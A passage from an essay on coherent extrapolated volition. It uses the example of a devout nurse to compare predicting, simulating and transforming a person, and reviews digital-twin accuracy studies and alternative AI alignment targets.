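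Yudkowsky can partly answer this, because he accepts that humanity's wishes may not cohere and forbids the machine to force an answer. In Arbital's example, people's extrapolated volitions converge on not being turned into paperclips by a machine but differ on pizza toppings, so the AI prevents the first and leaves the pizza alone. It could leave Mara's prayers alone for the same reason. The objection would then be that such a machine does less than its supporters hope. That objection concerns shared goals, and it would stand even if everyone's counterpart were numerically the same person as the original.

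### Predicting, simulating and transforming

A machine could try to learn what Mara's counterpart would want by *predicting* it from a model of her, by *simulating* a mind that does the thinking, or by *transforming* Mara into the counterpart and asking. Yudkowsky defines his target by imagining a transformation in which someone inserts new knowledge into your mind, has you think for a year, and watches what your opinions become after 50 years of growing up. But he wants the machine to estimate the result without doing any of this to you.

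In a comment on the post by crazy88 and co-author, Yudkowsky sketches how a prediction might work:

1. The machine observes someone and builds a model of how she makes decisions.
2. It separates what the model ultimately values from what it believes.
3. It replaces those beliefs with its own, which are more accurate.
4. It runs the model again.

If a man is about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water, a model of him with that belief corrected chooses water instead. Yudkowsky admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so getting coherent advice from it would take more than correcting a belief.

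Predicting what someone's idealized counterpart would want needn't create a second person. Mara's sister can guess that Mara would refuse the job if she saw the accounts without bringing a better-informed Mara into existence. The only interests at stake are those of Mara and the other people her choice affects. Yudkowsky makes the same point about his own ability to imagine people without creating them.

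But prediction may not be enough for 1,000 years of reflection. If each thought depends on the one before, the machine may have to run something that goes through them to find out where they lead. If it runs a conscious simulation while Mara is at work on the ward, there are then two people, for the same reason as in fission. The simulated woman may be lonely, and she may not want the machine to switch her off once she has answered. crazy88 and co-author discuss a method that would simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and bargain, and they worry about responsibility to the "potential moral agents" this might create.

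Simulating Mara's counterpart could also distort the counterpart's advice. If she expects to end when Mara makes up her mind, she has a reason to keep Mara undecided, whereas a hypothetical counterpart has nothing to lose by telling Mara the truth.

Yudkowsky considers a rule that the simulations must not be sentient, which he says could limit their accuracy. The lost accuracy would matter less for a whole population, where a machine might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something without knowing which people. He also worries that the rule could introduce biases, or prevent the machine from extrapolating our views on certain questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He grants that a solution good enough for the statistical aggregate may not match any individual's best decision, which means it might still be a poor guide to Mara.

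A simulation might also talk and reason like Mara without experiencing anything. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) consider a language model trained on a person's writing and recorded speech until it can answer as that person would. They assume that current and near-future models have no subjective experience. Such a model could still have the psychological links to the person that Parfit thinks matter in survival. They call these links without experience *Relation-D*, to distinguish them from Parfit's *Relation-R*.

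Iglesias and colleagues ask whether it could be rational to care about such a model for one's own sake, building on two cases from McMahan. In one, a missile will destroy your office within a minute, leaving just enough time to send the data for a living replica of you to Alaska. McMahan thinks most of us would rather leave a replica than nothing. In the other, somebody must go on a suicide mission, and he expects most people to send their replica and stay home. So we seem to care about a replica somewhat, but less than about ourselves. Iglesias and colleagues then suppose that the replicator is broken and the only machine available makes a perfect digital imitation. They are unsure whether you would have a self-interested reason to press the button, and they remain agnostic about whether the imitation would extend your self. *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious* (2025)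 is a reply in the same journal.

For Mara's purposes, an imitation without experience may be the better adviser. If it feels nothing, the machine can switch it off without depriving it of a life it was enjoying. It has never experienced a morning at the clinic, but it could still correctly predict what a woman who had would say.

Transformation changes Mara's actual life rather than adding a second person alongside her. It therefore needs Mara's consent in a way that a guess about her does not, whether or not the woman at the end is still Mara. It is also useless for advising her about the clinic job, because by the time the counterpart can answer, the woman who needed the advice has changed into the counterpart. Yudkowsky hopes that people will grow wiser at their own pace, until their decisions match their volitions well enough for them to vote directly.

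### Imitations that the person herself can check

Tests of existing language models give some idea of how well a machine can predict a particular person. Researchers give a model a person's survey answers, or an interview with her, ask it how she would answer other questions, and compare its answers with hers. They often call the model's imitation of her a *digital twin*.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often compare the twin's accuracy with the person's consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduces a set of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Its twins were 71.72% accurate on average across 17 tasks, while people who answered the same questions again were 81.72% consistent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *normalized* accuracy of about 88%.

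*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another study, in which twins based on interviews had a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes. Adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. The figures were 0.80 for a personality questionnaire and 0.66 for economic games, in which people make decisions about money. But a model given only people's demographics, such as age and sex, reached 0.74 on the social survey. Much of the twins' accuracy therefore came from information about what sort of person was answering.

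In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a full set of personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, and twins with only demographics had 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model can reach a score like this without any information about the person. If people's true answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would be wrong by 0.25 on average, for an accuracy of 0.75. The full data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, though the correlation remained modest. The average answers of twins and humans differed significantly on 105 of 164 outcomes.

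*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar pattern in personality questionnaires. Many models had small average errors because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. A twin given the fact that Mara is a devout nurse might correctly predict that the clinic job appeals to her, just as it would for any devout nurse, even if nothing in the model reflects that she has always tried to believe only what survives scrutiny.

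We know about these failures because the actual people answered the questions, but an idealized self can't be asked. Suppose two models correctly predict every answer Mara has ever given, but one predicts that she would lose her faith after 1,000 years of reflection and the other that she would keep it. We can't tell from her actual answers which is right. We could test small steps by having a model predict what Mara will say after reading the clinic's accounts, and then letting her read them. Success would be some evidence about what she would want after small changes like this, but very little about what she would want after centuries of thought.

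Because people can't check an extrapolated volition, some recent writers prefer a different target for AI. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls humanity's extrapolated volition "idealized but in practice unknowable". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recommends judging an AI against a specified target that people could in principle test. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes minimum standards that include accuracy and competence, which people can already check against the world.

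Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", an actual person who would look at the outcome before the machine acted and answer only yes or no. The judge could catch an obvious disaster. But Yudkowsky expects that something about even a very good future would horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. If the judge recoiled, the machine might have wrongly predicted what people would want, or it might have predicted correctly that people would change.
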